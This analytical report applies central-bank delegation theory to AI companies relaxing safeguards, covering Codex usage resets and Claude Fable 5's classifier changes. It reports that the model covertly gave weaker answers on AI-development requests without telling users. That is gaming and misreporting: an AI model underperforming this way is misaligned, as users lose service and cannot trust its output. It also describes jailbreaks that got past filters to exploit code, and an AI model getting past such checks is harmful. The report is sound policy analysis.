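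Linking two safeguards can make k irrelevant. Suppose staff run a biology filter and a hacking filter, are equally lenient about both, and may choose any two settings that add up to 1. Their leniency no longer affects the settings they choose, because they can relax one filter only by tightening the other. The loss is 0.042 per filter whatever k is, which is worse than the loss with separate floors when k = 0.2 but much better when k = 0.4. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that linking decisions can preserve some discretion even when k is above 0.5. Linking would work badly for a company if one new jailbreak technique meant that both filters had to become stricter at once.

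### Conditions for a single limit

The delegation model assumes that staff are biased, whereas Athey and colleagues derive the bias from time inconsistency. In their main example, a bank with full discretion sets inflation above the ideal by the same amount, U, in every state of the economy, where U measures how strongly the bank is tempted to create surprise inflation. The best policy is a legal cap on inflation, equivalent to a floor on strictness, and the cap should be lower when U is larger. The cap helps even when it doesn't bind, because people expect less inflation and the bank then wants to create less. If the bank would want more inflation than the best constant rate even in the state where the ideal rate is lowest, it should have no discretion.

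Their result requires the state to be private information and independent from one period to the next. The bank's desire for inflation must also be stronger in states that call for more of it. Finally, the distribution of states must satisfy a "monotone hazard condition". If P is the share of states below a given one and p is the density there, then in the main example (1 − P)/p has to fall, and P/p has to rise, as the state gets higher. A uniform distribution satisfies this condition. When all these requirements are met, the cap need not depend on the bank's past actions. Athey and colleagues also give examples where the hazard condition fails at just one point and the best arrangement does depend on the past.

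*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but also expects to learn more about their needs. The tempted self gives the future a weight β, between 0 and 1. The paper shows that the best commitment is a minimum level of savings, with free choice above it, if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. θ is the need for money now, F is the share of cases with a lower need and f is the density. When the density is smooth, the condition means that it must not drop too steeply. Roughly, a 1% rise in θ may reduce the density by at most 6% if β is 0.8, and by at most 3% if β is 0.5. A simple minimum is therefore best for almost any distribution when temptation is weak. Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. Where the condition fails, it helps to forbid some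 intermediate choices as well.

Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of these results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. The best arrangement can include "money burning", a deliberate waste attached to certain choices, sometimes even those made in the cases of greatest need. The equivalent for a safeguard might be a tedious procedure for choosing the laxest setting, which is useful only because it discourages people who don't need that setting.

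Nobody is likely to measure how often each setting of a biology classifier is the right one, so a company can't check these conditions exactly. The safest inference comes from *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), which found that a single range of permitted choices is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. If staff are very lenient and the right settings cluster around two values, say one for ordinary traffic and one for an active attack, the board might do better to permit two settings and ban everything in between.

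### Strict officials, escape clauses and performance contracts

Economists proposed several other remedies for the inflation bias. The delegation model gives the following losses for each remedy if the company sets it up perfectly.

| Remedy | Loss if k = 0.2 | Loss if k = 0.4 | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-minded official | 0.027 | 0.055 | The official's real preferences before the appointment |
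| Escape clause | 0.029 | 0.075 | Whether the situation is unusual enough |
| Performance contract | 0 | 0 | How strict the safeguard actually was |

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. This lowers inflation, but the banker responds too little to large shocks, so employment varies more than it should. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation much more weight than society does, but still gives some weight to employment.

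In the delegation model, such an official prefers t − k but also gives a relative weight of w to staying close to the launch standard of 0.5, and so sets the safeguard at (t − k + 0.5w)/(1 + w). A weight of zero gives full discretion, and an infinite weight gives the fixed rule. The best w is 12k², which leaves a loss of k²/(1 + 12k²). But if k is 0.2 and a new attack raises t to 1, an official with the best w would set the safeguard at only 0.70, while ordinary staff would set it at 0.8. A company would presumably want someone who is reluctant to relax a safeguard but quick to tighten it.

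Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes changing the target instead. If a central bank tends to overshoot its inflation target by a known amount, the government can lower the target by that amount. In the simple case, this removes the bias without weakening the response to shocks. The equivalent here is to hire someone exactly k stricter than ordinary staff, who would therefore choose t every time.

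Both versions have the advantage that nobody needs to measure the results. But the company has to know what the candidate really wants, and anyone who hopes to get the job has a reason to sound strict. The appointment also has to last, because it doesn't bind executives if they can dismiss a strict official as soon as customers complain.

In 1989, Robert Flood and Peter Isard analysed a policy of following a simple rule in normal times and using discretion when shocks are large. In the delegation model, the best such escape clause keeps the safeguard at 0.5 unless t is more than k away from it, and then lets staff choose. Its average loss happens to equal that of the best floor. Unlike the floor, however, the escape clause needs someone other than the staff to check t and confirm that the situation is unusual. If staff decide this themselves, they will invoke the clause whenever they want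 a different setting, which amounts to full discretion. The clause can also create a soft budget constraint if customers come to count on exemptions.

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government appoints a strict central banker and can overrule him or her, but faces a penalty for doing so. It is willing to accept the penalty only after an extreme shock. The banker foresees this and, in extreme cases, gives way enough to avoid being overruled. The government still has to see the shock, but it doesn't have to prove to a judge or anyone else that the shock occurred.

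A company could similarly penalize staff for going below 0.5 but not for going above it. With k = 0.2, a penalty of 0.16 makes them relax the safeguard only when t is below 0.3, exactly as the verified escape clause would. If the penalty is useless paperwork, it adds 0.048 to the average loss, raising it to 0.077, which is worse than under full discretion. Moving money from one department's budget to another's would avoid most of this waste. Kehoe's *The Veil of Discretion* proposes a mild form of this idea, in which the Federal Reserve would have to explain itself to Congress whenever it missed a numerical target by more than a set amount.

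Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, tied the central banker's reward to realised inflation. This removes the bias and keeps the best response to shocks, even if the bank has private information. In the delegation model, the company pays staff 2k for each unit of strictness. Staff then minimise (s − t + k)² − 2ks by choosing s = t, and nobody else has to observe t. Small mistakes about k do little harm, since a contract designed for k = 0.3 loses only 0.01 if the true value is 0.2 or 0.4. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* likewise finds that a contract of this type does better than Svensson's target when the banker's preferences are uncertain.

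The contract is easily the best remedy on these numbers, yet governments have rarely used one. Athey and colleagues consider this the main fact that research on such contracts has to explain. A contract relies on officials caring about their own pay, and it can be expensive. *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* (Chortareas and Miller, 2000) shows that part of the bias remains if the government cares about that expense.

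An AI company would also have trouble measuring how strict a biology filter is, because nobody publishes that figure the way statistical offices regularly publish inflation. Staff who earn a bonus for blocking more requests could block more harmless ones. If they lose money for each harmful request that somebody later finds in the logs, they have a reason to stop looking. A workable contract would probably need outside testers who send the system both harmful and harmless requests and keep those requests secret from the staff.

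### Rare disasters, new capabilities and competition

In the delegation model, an error of 0.2 is equally bad in either direction, which is hard to defend for a filter against biological weapons. If lax errors count M times as much as strict ones, the best floor is k√M, and staff have no discretion once k(1 + √M) reaches 1. With k = 0.2, the floor rises from 0.2 when M is 1 to 0.4 when M is 4. When M is 16, the floor is 0.8 and binds in every case. Severe harm can therefore justify a fixed rule even when staff are only slightly too lenient.

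Rarity also weakens the main argument for discretion, that staff know the system from running it. If a filter's setting creates a 1% chance of disaster each year, someone who runs it for ten years has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. That person will learn a great deal about the doctors it blocks but almost nothing about the disaster. It makes sense to let staff decide matters they can learn about, such as which medical questions are harmless, and to base the floor on outside estimates of the worst harm.

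Those estimates may be poor too. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that when a principal is unsure how likely the different states are, the best protection is a cap drawn at random. A company that chose its floor this way would have trouble explaining the choice to the victims of an attack.

New capabilities cause a different problem because they change how strict safeguards should be. Athey and colleagues assume that the state in one period is independent of the state in the next. But when a model gets better at biology, the same filter setting lets more dangerous help through until somebody changes it. Suppose the range of t moves from 0–1 to 0.3–1.3. With k = 0.2, an old floor of 0.2 now binds in only 10% of cases, and the loss is 0.038, compared with 0.040 without a floor, so the unchanged floor has lost nearly all its effect.

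If a public test can measure the new capability, the floor can rise with the score. Athey and colleagues likewise expect an inflation cap to vary with anything outsiders can observe. The mathematics gets harder when only insiders see the change. Halac and Yared extend the model of Amador and colleagues to shocks that persist over time. *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model* finds that a central bank with private information should have upper and lower limits on inflation that both depend on past events. For an AI company, that might mean giving staff less room to relax safeguards after a year in which they had already relaxed one several times.

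Competition mostly affects k. If a rival releases a more permissive model and the staff's bias doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, a floor of 0.2 becomes slightly worse than the fixed rule. The floor should then rise to 0.4, but the directors who would have to raise it are under the same competitive pressure. A performance contract written for the old bias would lose 0.04. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, show that a strict-minded official can still help alongside a contract or a target if the bias varies and the terms can't be adjusted for every change.

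Competition can also lower t. If a rival's model already answers a question, refusing it prevents less harm, and some relaxation may be right. Staff under pressure have a reason to make this argument whether or not it is true, and outsiders see only that the setting has become laxer. A company can at least partly check the argument by requiring someone outside the team to put the same requests to the rival's model before anyone changes the threshold.

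## Usage limits relaxed by staff: the Codex resets

In Barro and Gordon's model, the outcome depends on what outsiders expect staff to do. The clearest public record of how such expectations form is about a usage limit rather than a safeguard. During 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex and whom users call Tibo, repeatedly refilled customers' partly used allowances. He announced these resets on X, usually without warning.

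Codex subscribers get a weekly allowance, and some plans add a smaller one for each five-hour period. In *Beyond rate limits*, Cohen (2026) explains that such limits smooth demand and help share access fairly, but that a hard stop frustrates people who are getting value from the product. OpenAI sells credits to customers who want to continue past the limit, while a reset lets them continue for free.

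### The resets and their stated reasons

Codex Resets, a website that tracks Sottiaux's posts, logs 28 announcements between 2 March and 17 July, about one every five days. There may have been an earlier reset in February, when OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app, but *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* cites only Reddit posts as evidence for it. Six announcements followed in March. AI CERTS's *Managing Developer Tools After OpenAI Codex Limit Resets* links one reset to an incident on 6–7 March, when Codex used up allowances faster than expected.

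The table lists the stated reasons from 7 April onward. Sottiaux posted all the announcements except the one on 21 April, which came from OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 3 million weekly users | Milestone |
| 9 April | New $100 plan | Launch |
| 16 April | Codex's first anniversary | Goodwill |
| 20 April | Ten-minute outage | Fault |
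| 21 April | 4 million users | Milestone |
| 27 April | A good week | Goodwill |
| 16 May | Problem under investigation | Fault |
| 23 May | Allowances draining too fast | Fault |
| 31 May | None | Goodwill |
| 3 June | Three incidents in 24 hours | Fault |
| 17 June | None | Goodwill |
| 26, 28 and 29 June | Reports of allowances draining too fast | Fault |
| 9 July | A new colleague joined | Goodwill |
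| 10 July (twice) | Thanks to users | Goodwill |
| 12 July | Trouble with saved resets | Fault |
| 13, 14 and 15 July | 7, 8 and 9 million users | Milestone |
| 17 July | Thanks to the team, and the weekend | Goodwill |

Of these 22 resets, 8 were for faults, 5 for milestones and 1 for a launch. The other 8 were gestures of goodwill, 2 of them with no reason. The categories are rough, since the resets of 9 and 10 July coincided with a batch of product updates and could count as launch promotions. On 12 and 13 July, Sottiaux gave out "banked" resets, which customers can save for later. Excluding those, there were 6 direct resets between 9 and 17 July. The blogger Max Woolf also counted 6, according to Fang Han's essay *About Tibo's Resets* (2026).

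Only the milestone resets followed anything like a rule. In April, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026), Altman promised a reset at every further million users up to 10 million. The condition was looser than it looked, because the way users were counted changed and only OpenAI could see the number. The April figure covered weekly Codex users, but by July Sottiaux was counting active users of Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, together. None of Sottiaux's logged posts mentions 5 or 6 million. Still, customers could roughly predict these resets, and the promise had a stated end.

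Other resets did not depend on that promise. On 8 August, shortly after Fang Han predicted no more resets, Sottiaux refilled all paid accounts and promised a "performative reset" for the following Monday. Feng concluded that month in *The Codex Reset Party Is Over. No More Free Eggs* that the giveaway had ended, because Codex had passed 11 million users and six days had gone by without a reset.

The resets continued in October, when Sottiaux pledged a product improvement or a reset every day for 28 days. Codex Resets' *Tibo's 28-day Codex challenge* logs five direct resets and one banked reset in the first 13 days, from 5 to 17 October. On the second day OpenAI shipped several improvements, but Sottiaux also reset the limits because "the vote is clear and the community demands a reset". He added that the game seemed rigged in favour of resets, but those were the rules for now. No other announcement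 in the record attributes a reset so openly to customers' demands.

### How a free refill can hurt

A direct reset brings the balance up to 100% and can also replace the current seven-day period with a new one. In an example from OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, a week due to end on Friday restarts on Tuesday, so the next refill comes the following Tuesday instead of that Friday. Fang Han calls the change in the balance a top-up and the change of date a calendar shift. A top-up does no harm and helps most when the customer has run out, but a calendar shift can help or hurt, depending on when the customer has work to do.

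Suppose a customer has a full allowance and expects a refill on day 3. OpenAI resets everyone's allowance today, which adds nothing to this customer's balance but moves the refill to day 7. The customer has two tasks, each needing 80% of a weekly allowance on the day it arrives.

| Tasks arrive on | Without the reset (refills on days 3 and 10) | With the reset (refill on day 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 2 and 4 | Both get done | Only the first gets done |
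| Days 6 and 8 | Only the first gets done | Both get done |

In the first case, the customer spends 80% of the allowance on day 2. It would have been full again by day 4 without the reset, but with the reset only 20% is left. In the second case, neither of the old refill dates falls between the tasks, but the new one does.

In *Questions about an unexpected Codex usage reset and new quota period*, jiaobinshi (2026), a Codex customer, reports having about 70% of a weekly allowance left on 3 June, with a refill due on 7 June. The next day the balance was 100% and the refill date was 11 June. OpenAI support confirmed that a manual reset had replaced the old period, including whatever remained in it. Before 11 June, the customer could have used up to 170% of a weekly allowance on the old schedule, but only 100% on the new one. The cumulative allowance under the new schedule becomes larger on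 11 June (200% to 170%) and smaller again on 14 June (200% to 270%). Until another reset, the customer alternates between being 30 points ahead and 70 points behind.

The gain or loss from a reset becomes permanent when the subscription ends. In the forum thread *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage*, a customer with 77% of their usage left in mid-July gained 23 points from a reset. But it also moved their last refill from 9 August to 11 August, a day after the subscription ended on 10 August. OpenAI staff replied that the company had deployed a fix, and told anyone still affected to contact support. The company's help page still describes changed refill dates as a normal effect of resets, so the fix evidently did not change the basic mechanism.

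### The banked reset

OpenAI introduced the banked reset on about 12 June. Customers who planned their usage carefully had complained that surprise refills could leave them worse off, and *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex and a method to get a Reset*, a forum thread from the launch, attributes the change to those complaints. A banked reset stays in the customer's account until they use it or it expires, and the existing refill date does not change in the meantime. The launch offer included one free reset and more for referring friends, although several subscribers in the thread never received theirs.

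Banked resets moved part of the decision from discretion to fixed rules. A customer can use one only when at least one of the allowances it covers is below 80%, and Codex can redeem one for the customer only when 10% or less of a main allowance remains. OpenAI still decides whether to offer resets, and it picks the recipients, the limits covered and the expiry date for each offer. It calls free resets "discretionary promotional benefits, with no guaranteed availability or schedule".

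OpenAI's support staff have much less freedom than Sottiaux. Under the same policy, they don't give courtesy resets, replace expired ones or review whether somebody should have received one. But Feng reported in August that Sottiaux had told users they might earn an individual reset by giving substantive feedback. A customer who wanted an exception therefore had more reason to write to Sottiaux, the head of the product, than to support.

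Direct resets also continued, with the next on 17 June and three more before the end of the month. On 28 June Sottiaux explained that he had chosen a direct reset because some customers had already saved three banked ones. These unexpected resets make a banked reset less valuable. If a customer redeems one at 10:00 and OpenAI resets everyone's limits at 10:30, the second reset adds almost nothing and the customer doesn't get the banked one back.

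By September, OpenAI was also selling instant resets to some subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*, a purchase brings forward the normal weekly allowance rather than adding a separate one. Customers who can buy a reset at a posted price have less need to persuade anyone to grant them one.

### What customers learned to expect

Many customers started watching for resets. *Check if Codex limit is reset today* recommends a site, separate from Codex Resets, built only to show whether the limits had reset that day. Feng checked X first thing every morning. In *Why did the weekly count start over from scratch?* (2026), a customer without an X account asked how they were supposed to find out, and another user replied that they had added X to their daily reading to keep up.

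An announced reset also gave customers a reason to use up their remaining allowance. Sottiaux promised the August reset for Monday, and anything left on Sunday would not carry over. One developer asked whether he should run projects he didn't need. Fang Han compares this with US federal agencies, which spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of their budget year as in an average earlier week. Feng had seven subscriptions to Codex and its rival Claude Code during the July resets. When a Codex allowance was nearly gone, Feng started many large tasks at once, because Codex lets running tasks continue after the allowance reaches zero.

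The best evidence about expectations comes from a new customer who had never heard of the resets. In *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage*, the customer describes seeing the balance return to 100% several times, assuming that it refilled every night, and then using up a week's allowance in one day. Nobody at OpenAI had promised daily refills. The customer inferred a policy from what staff did and lost out when staff turned out to be stricter. Barro and Gordon's outsiders also judge by behaviour, but they work out the policymaker's incentives, while this customer only extended a pattern.

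Some customers would have preferred fewer surprises to more free usage. One who paid €230 a month told OpenAI that it could give away as many resets as it liked, but that a predictable service would be better. Others asked for a fixed weekly refill day, or for top-ups that didn't change the refill date. The October votes on Codex Resets are weak evidence of the same preference. The one banked reset won 97% approval, against 80% to 94% for the direct ones. Most of the product improvements got less than 30%, so voters liked free usage in either form. These voters were the customers keen enough to visit the site.

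### Complaints, faults and the bill

The late June resets come closest to a soft budget constraint, in which people who are rescued once learn to ask again. Customers had reported that their allowances were draining too quickly. On 26 June, Sottiaux refilled everyone's allowance although the investigation had not found a widespread problem, and he did so twice more in the next three days. But the complaints may have been justified. The team had traced a similar report in May to a fault in how Codex reused earlier work, and businesses ordinarily compensate customers for faults. OpenAI doesn't publish the complaint records that could distinguish between the two explanations. Many of the forum complaints are about the resets themselves, and a customer seeking another free refill would have no reason to make those.

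The resets also don't show a steady erosion of the limit. Codex Resets logs six announcements in March, six in April, three in May, five in June and eight in the first 17 days of July. A reset leaves the size of the weekly allowance unchanged. OpenAI also partly reversed one loosening. Codex had no five-hour limit for anyone in mid-July, but OpenAI now lists one again for its Plus and Business Standard plans.

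The resets were also not clearly a mistake from OpenAI's point of view. Altman had promised some of them in advance, and the rest may have been good marketing while Codex was gaining users very quickly. On 27 April Sottiaux joked that one shouldn't reset the limits for fun because "it costs money", and then did it anyway because "the vibes are good". The cost may be smaller than it looks. Fang Han points out that OpenAI pays only for the extra computing that customers go on to use, and someone whose balance rises from 80% to 100% may use none of it. OpenAI, not outsiders, pays for the resets, and it can stop them when they get too expensive.

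## How misuse safeguards changed after release

The Codex resets affected only a usage limit. Among safeguards against misuse, those on Claude Fable 5 have the most detailed public record of changes after release, because Anthropic altered the model's filters several times and usually explained why.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Label that best fits the published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with very broad filters | Starting point |
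| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make hidden limits on AI-development requests visible | Tightening for ordinary users, unknown effect on misses |
| 12 June | US export controls, after which Anthropic suspends the model | Tightening |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter hacking classifier | Tightening |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | Probably recalibration |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Recalibration for defensive coding, loosening for finding flaws in source code |
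| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | No clear change for ordinary users |

### The launch settings

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic extended the block to most requests about biology and chemistry. It worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for dangerous research, and the models had also become better at practical science. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

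Anthropic knew that such a broad filter would block many harmless questions. It explained in August that waiting for a more accurate one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It said from the start that it would narrow the filters, so outsiders had little reason to expect the launch settings to last. Time inconsistency depends on such expectations and is therefore a weak explanation for the first relaxations.

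The announcement included some evidence on whether the hacking safeguards missed harmful requests. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking tasks. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. One outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The announcement gave no comparable figures for biology, so outsiders had a baseline for judging later changes to the hacking safeguards but much less evidence for judging changes to the biology safeguards.

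### Hidden limits become visible

Anthropic responded fastest to a complaint about AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours of the launch over one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. When Fable 5 detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately gave weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

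Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI thought the policy would concentrate power, because Anthropic would keep using the full model for its own research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible.

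*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so engineers need time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, and Anthropic had chosen one to launch quickly with very few false positives. Under the new arrangement, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did.

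The critics won more openness, but Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred no restriction at all. Developers could also expect more harmless requests to trigger the safeguard, so the change made it stricter for them. The new version could miss more or fewer of the requests it is meant to catch. Users who learn that the filter has caught a request can rephrase it and try again, but a wider filter leaves less room for doing so. Anthropic published no error rates for the new version, and the 0.03% estimate applied to the old one.

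The episode shows how quickly complaints can change a safeguard. It also suggests that the number of blocked requests matters less than who sends them. A restriction on 0.03% of traffic forced a public apology within about a day because it affected AI researchers with large audiences. Anthropic had also blocked nearly all biology questions at the same time, but that filter stayed in place for two months.

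### Export controls and a stricter hacking classifier

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

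The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had bypassed only the safety margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless.

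Anthropic trained a stricter classifier anyway, working closely with the government. It reported that the new version blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. The change tightened the safeguards, but the 99% figure covers only that one technique. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives or for the overall miss rate before and after the change. According to the company, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

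If Anthropic's account is right, it made the filter stricter than it thought the reported behaviour deserved, because the alternative was to keep its best model off the market. Failing to block misuse had become worse for the company than any number of complaints. Outside pressure of this kind can correct a company that ignores harm to others, but the response may be out of proportion to the harm. All of Fable 5's users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over something that Anthropic considered minor.

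The government's influence outlasted the ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. If either company later began to loosen its safeguards, it would therefore face government pressure to stay strict that had hardly existed at the start of the month.

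Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It proposes scoring how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily somebody could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity, which is close to a rule for tightening a safeguard. In the same post, Anthropic promises to reduce false positives but sets no condition for relaxing a classifier, so staff kept their discretion over when to do so.

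After the model returned, many users thought it had become less intelligent. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that an outside benchmarking group found the cause in a day. The underlying model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Even users who are notified of each fallback can evidently misread the overall effect, so a company can't rely on complaints to identify which safeguard needs adjusting.

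### The biology update

Complaints about the biology safeguards had been growing since June. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) says it had become a running joke that harmless questions were blocked, and mentions reports of sessions that stopped mid-task. The update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over the request, by about 85%. It allowed everyday health questions and ordinary school biology, and gave health workers more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

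Constantin's headline calls the change a loosening, while the article describes it as "a rewrite, not a removal". Deciding between these descriptions requires the false-negative rates of the old and new classifiers, and Anthropic gives neither in the text of its announcement.

Given the 85% reduction, the update can only be a pure recalibration if harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends) made up no more than 15% of what the classifier blocked at launch. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model, and the new one sends only 150 of them. If Anthropic still wanted to block more than 150 of the original 1,000, some of those requests must now be getting through.

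That seems likely, because the launch filter blocked almost all biology questions, and far more people ask about a rash than about altering a virus. But passing this test isn't enough, because the 150 requests that the new classifier blocks could include many harmless ones, and the 850 that it lets through could include some dangerous ones. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful biology requests and publishing the two scores.

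Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 in June, but by August blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to a malicious user, but does not compare it with Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 gives better answers to dangerous questions than Opus 4.8 did, the safeguard has become weaker even for requests that the classifier catches, and counting fallbacks would not reveal this.

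"Probably recalibration" is a fair label on the available evidence. The update also did what Anthropic had promised at launch, in an area where the company had openly chosen a crude filter to save time. There is little reason to count it as erosion without some sign that the new classifier misses more misuse.

### What Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 changed

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and its hacking safeguards are the best documented of the series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests for both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests. The new classifiers blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks, such as repairing known flaws or responding to an attack, than Fable 5's had. They also reached the maximum score on a set of harmful hacking requests. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per task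 and retry whenever a classifier blocked it.

Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. For defensive coding, the evidence supports calling the change a recalibration. However, a perfect test score can't show whether a classifier has a comfortable margin or has only just passed.

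With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also changed what it wanted to block. In June, the company had cited finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that its classifiers should stop. From September, any user could ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, which is the code programmers write. The classifiers still blocked the same request for compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic reasoned that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't.

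The September policy is looser than the June one because it permits requests that Anthropic classed in June as potentially harmful, though it may well be a good policy. The change also makes error rates harder to compare. Once the company permits a request, answering it no longer counts as a miss, and blocking it counts as a false positive. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 of 100 requests to find flaws in source code. It has 10 misses under the June policy, but no misses and 90 false positives under the September policy. If engineers then retrain it to allow all 100, both published error rates would be zero, although all 100 requests now get an answer. To detect erosion of its safeguards, a company would have to keep some of its old test requests with their old labels and report how the new system handles them.

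The change came less than three months after the government suspended Fable 5 over a report about finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials approved the new policy, or whether it would allow what the Amazon researchers did. The company had argued in June that the researchers' work was routine and defensive, so it may have been correcting a filter it had always thought too strict.

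Anthropic balanced this permission with a wider safety margin elsewhere, because the new model is better at hacking. paddo points to a footnote in Anthropic's results, which says that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. Customers and rivals can see from this figure how much the strict safeguards reduced performance, but nobody can produce an equally simple figure for the attacks they prevented. paddo adds that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model.

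The model's trained refusals changed too. Anthropic tested them separately from the classifiers, using harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The table restates the results as the two kinds of error.

| Setting | Harmful requests assisted, Fable 5 | Harmful requests assisted, Fable 5.1 | Harmless requests refused, Fable 5 | Harmless requests refused, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct developer access, no standing instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% | 0.01% | 0% |
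| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's instructions | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Fable 5.1 refuses fewer harmless requests and assists with about the same share of harmful ones, as a recalibration should. With direct access and no standing instructions, the model assists with a clearly larger share of harmful requests, and it had almost no false positives left to remove, so this layer became looser by the definition used here. Anthropic found a similar gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and attributes most of it to questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic also grades these answers conservatively, so the figures may overstate the harm. Still, this is one of the few cases where a company has published a rising miss rate, and no complaint or announced decision prompted the rise.

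Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help somebody with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong hacking and biology safeguards for all Fable users, and recently expanded verification programmes for organisations that need the less restricted Mythos. This is consistent with stable safeguards for the public and weaker ones for a growing group of vetted users, but the announcement gives no miss rate that would show whether the public safeguards stayed as strong.

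The model's abilities had grown in the meantime. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next level of biological risk, but asked what score would have changed the decision. Without a stated threshold, the company has discretion over when improving capabilities call for stricter safeguards, and it can become laxer by leaving its safeguards unchanged as its models improve.

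### ChatGPT's restrictions

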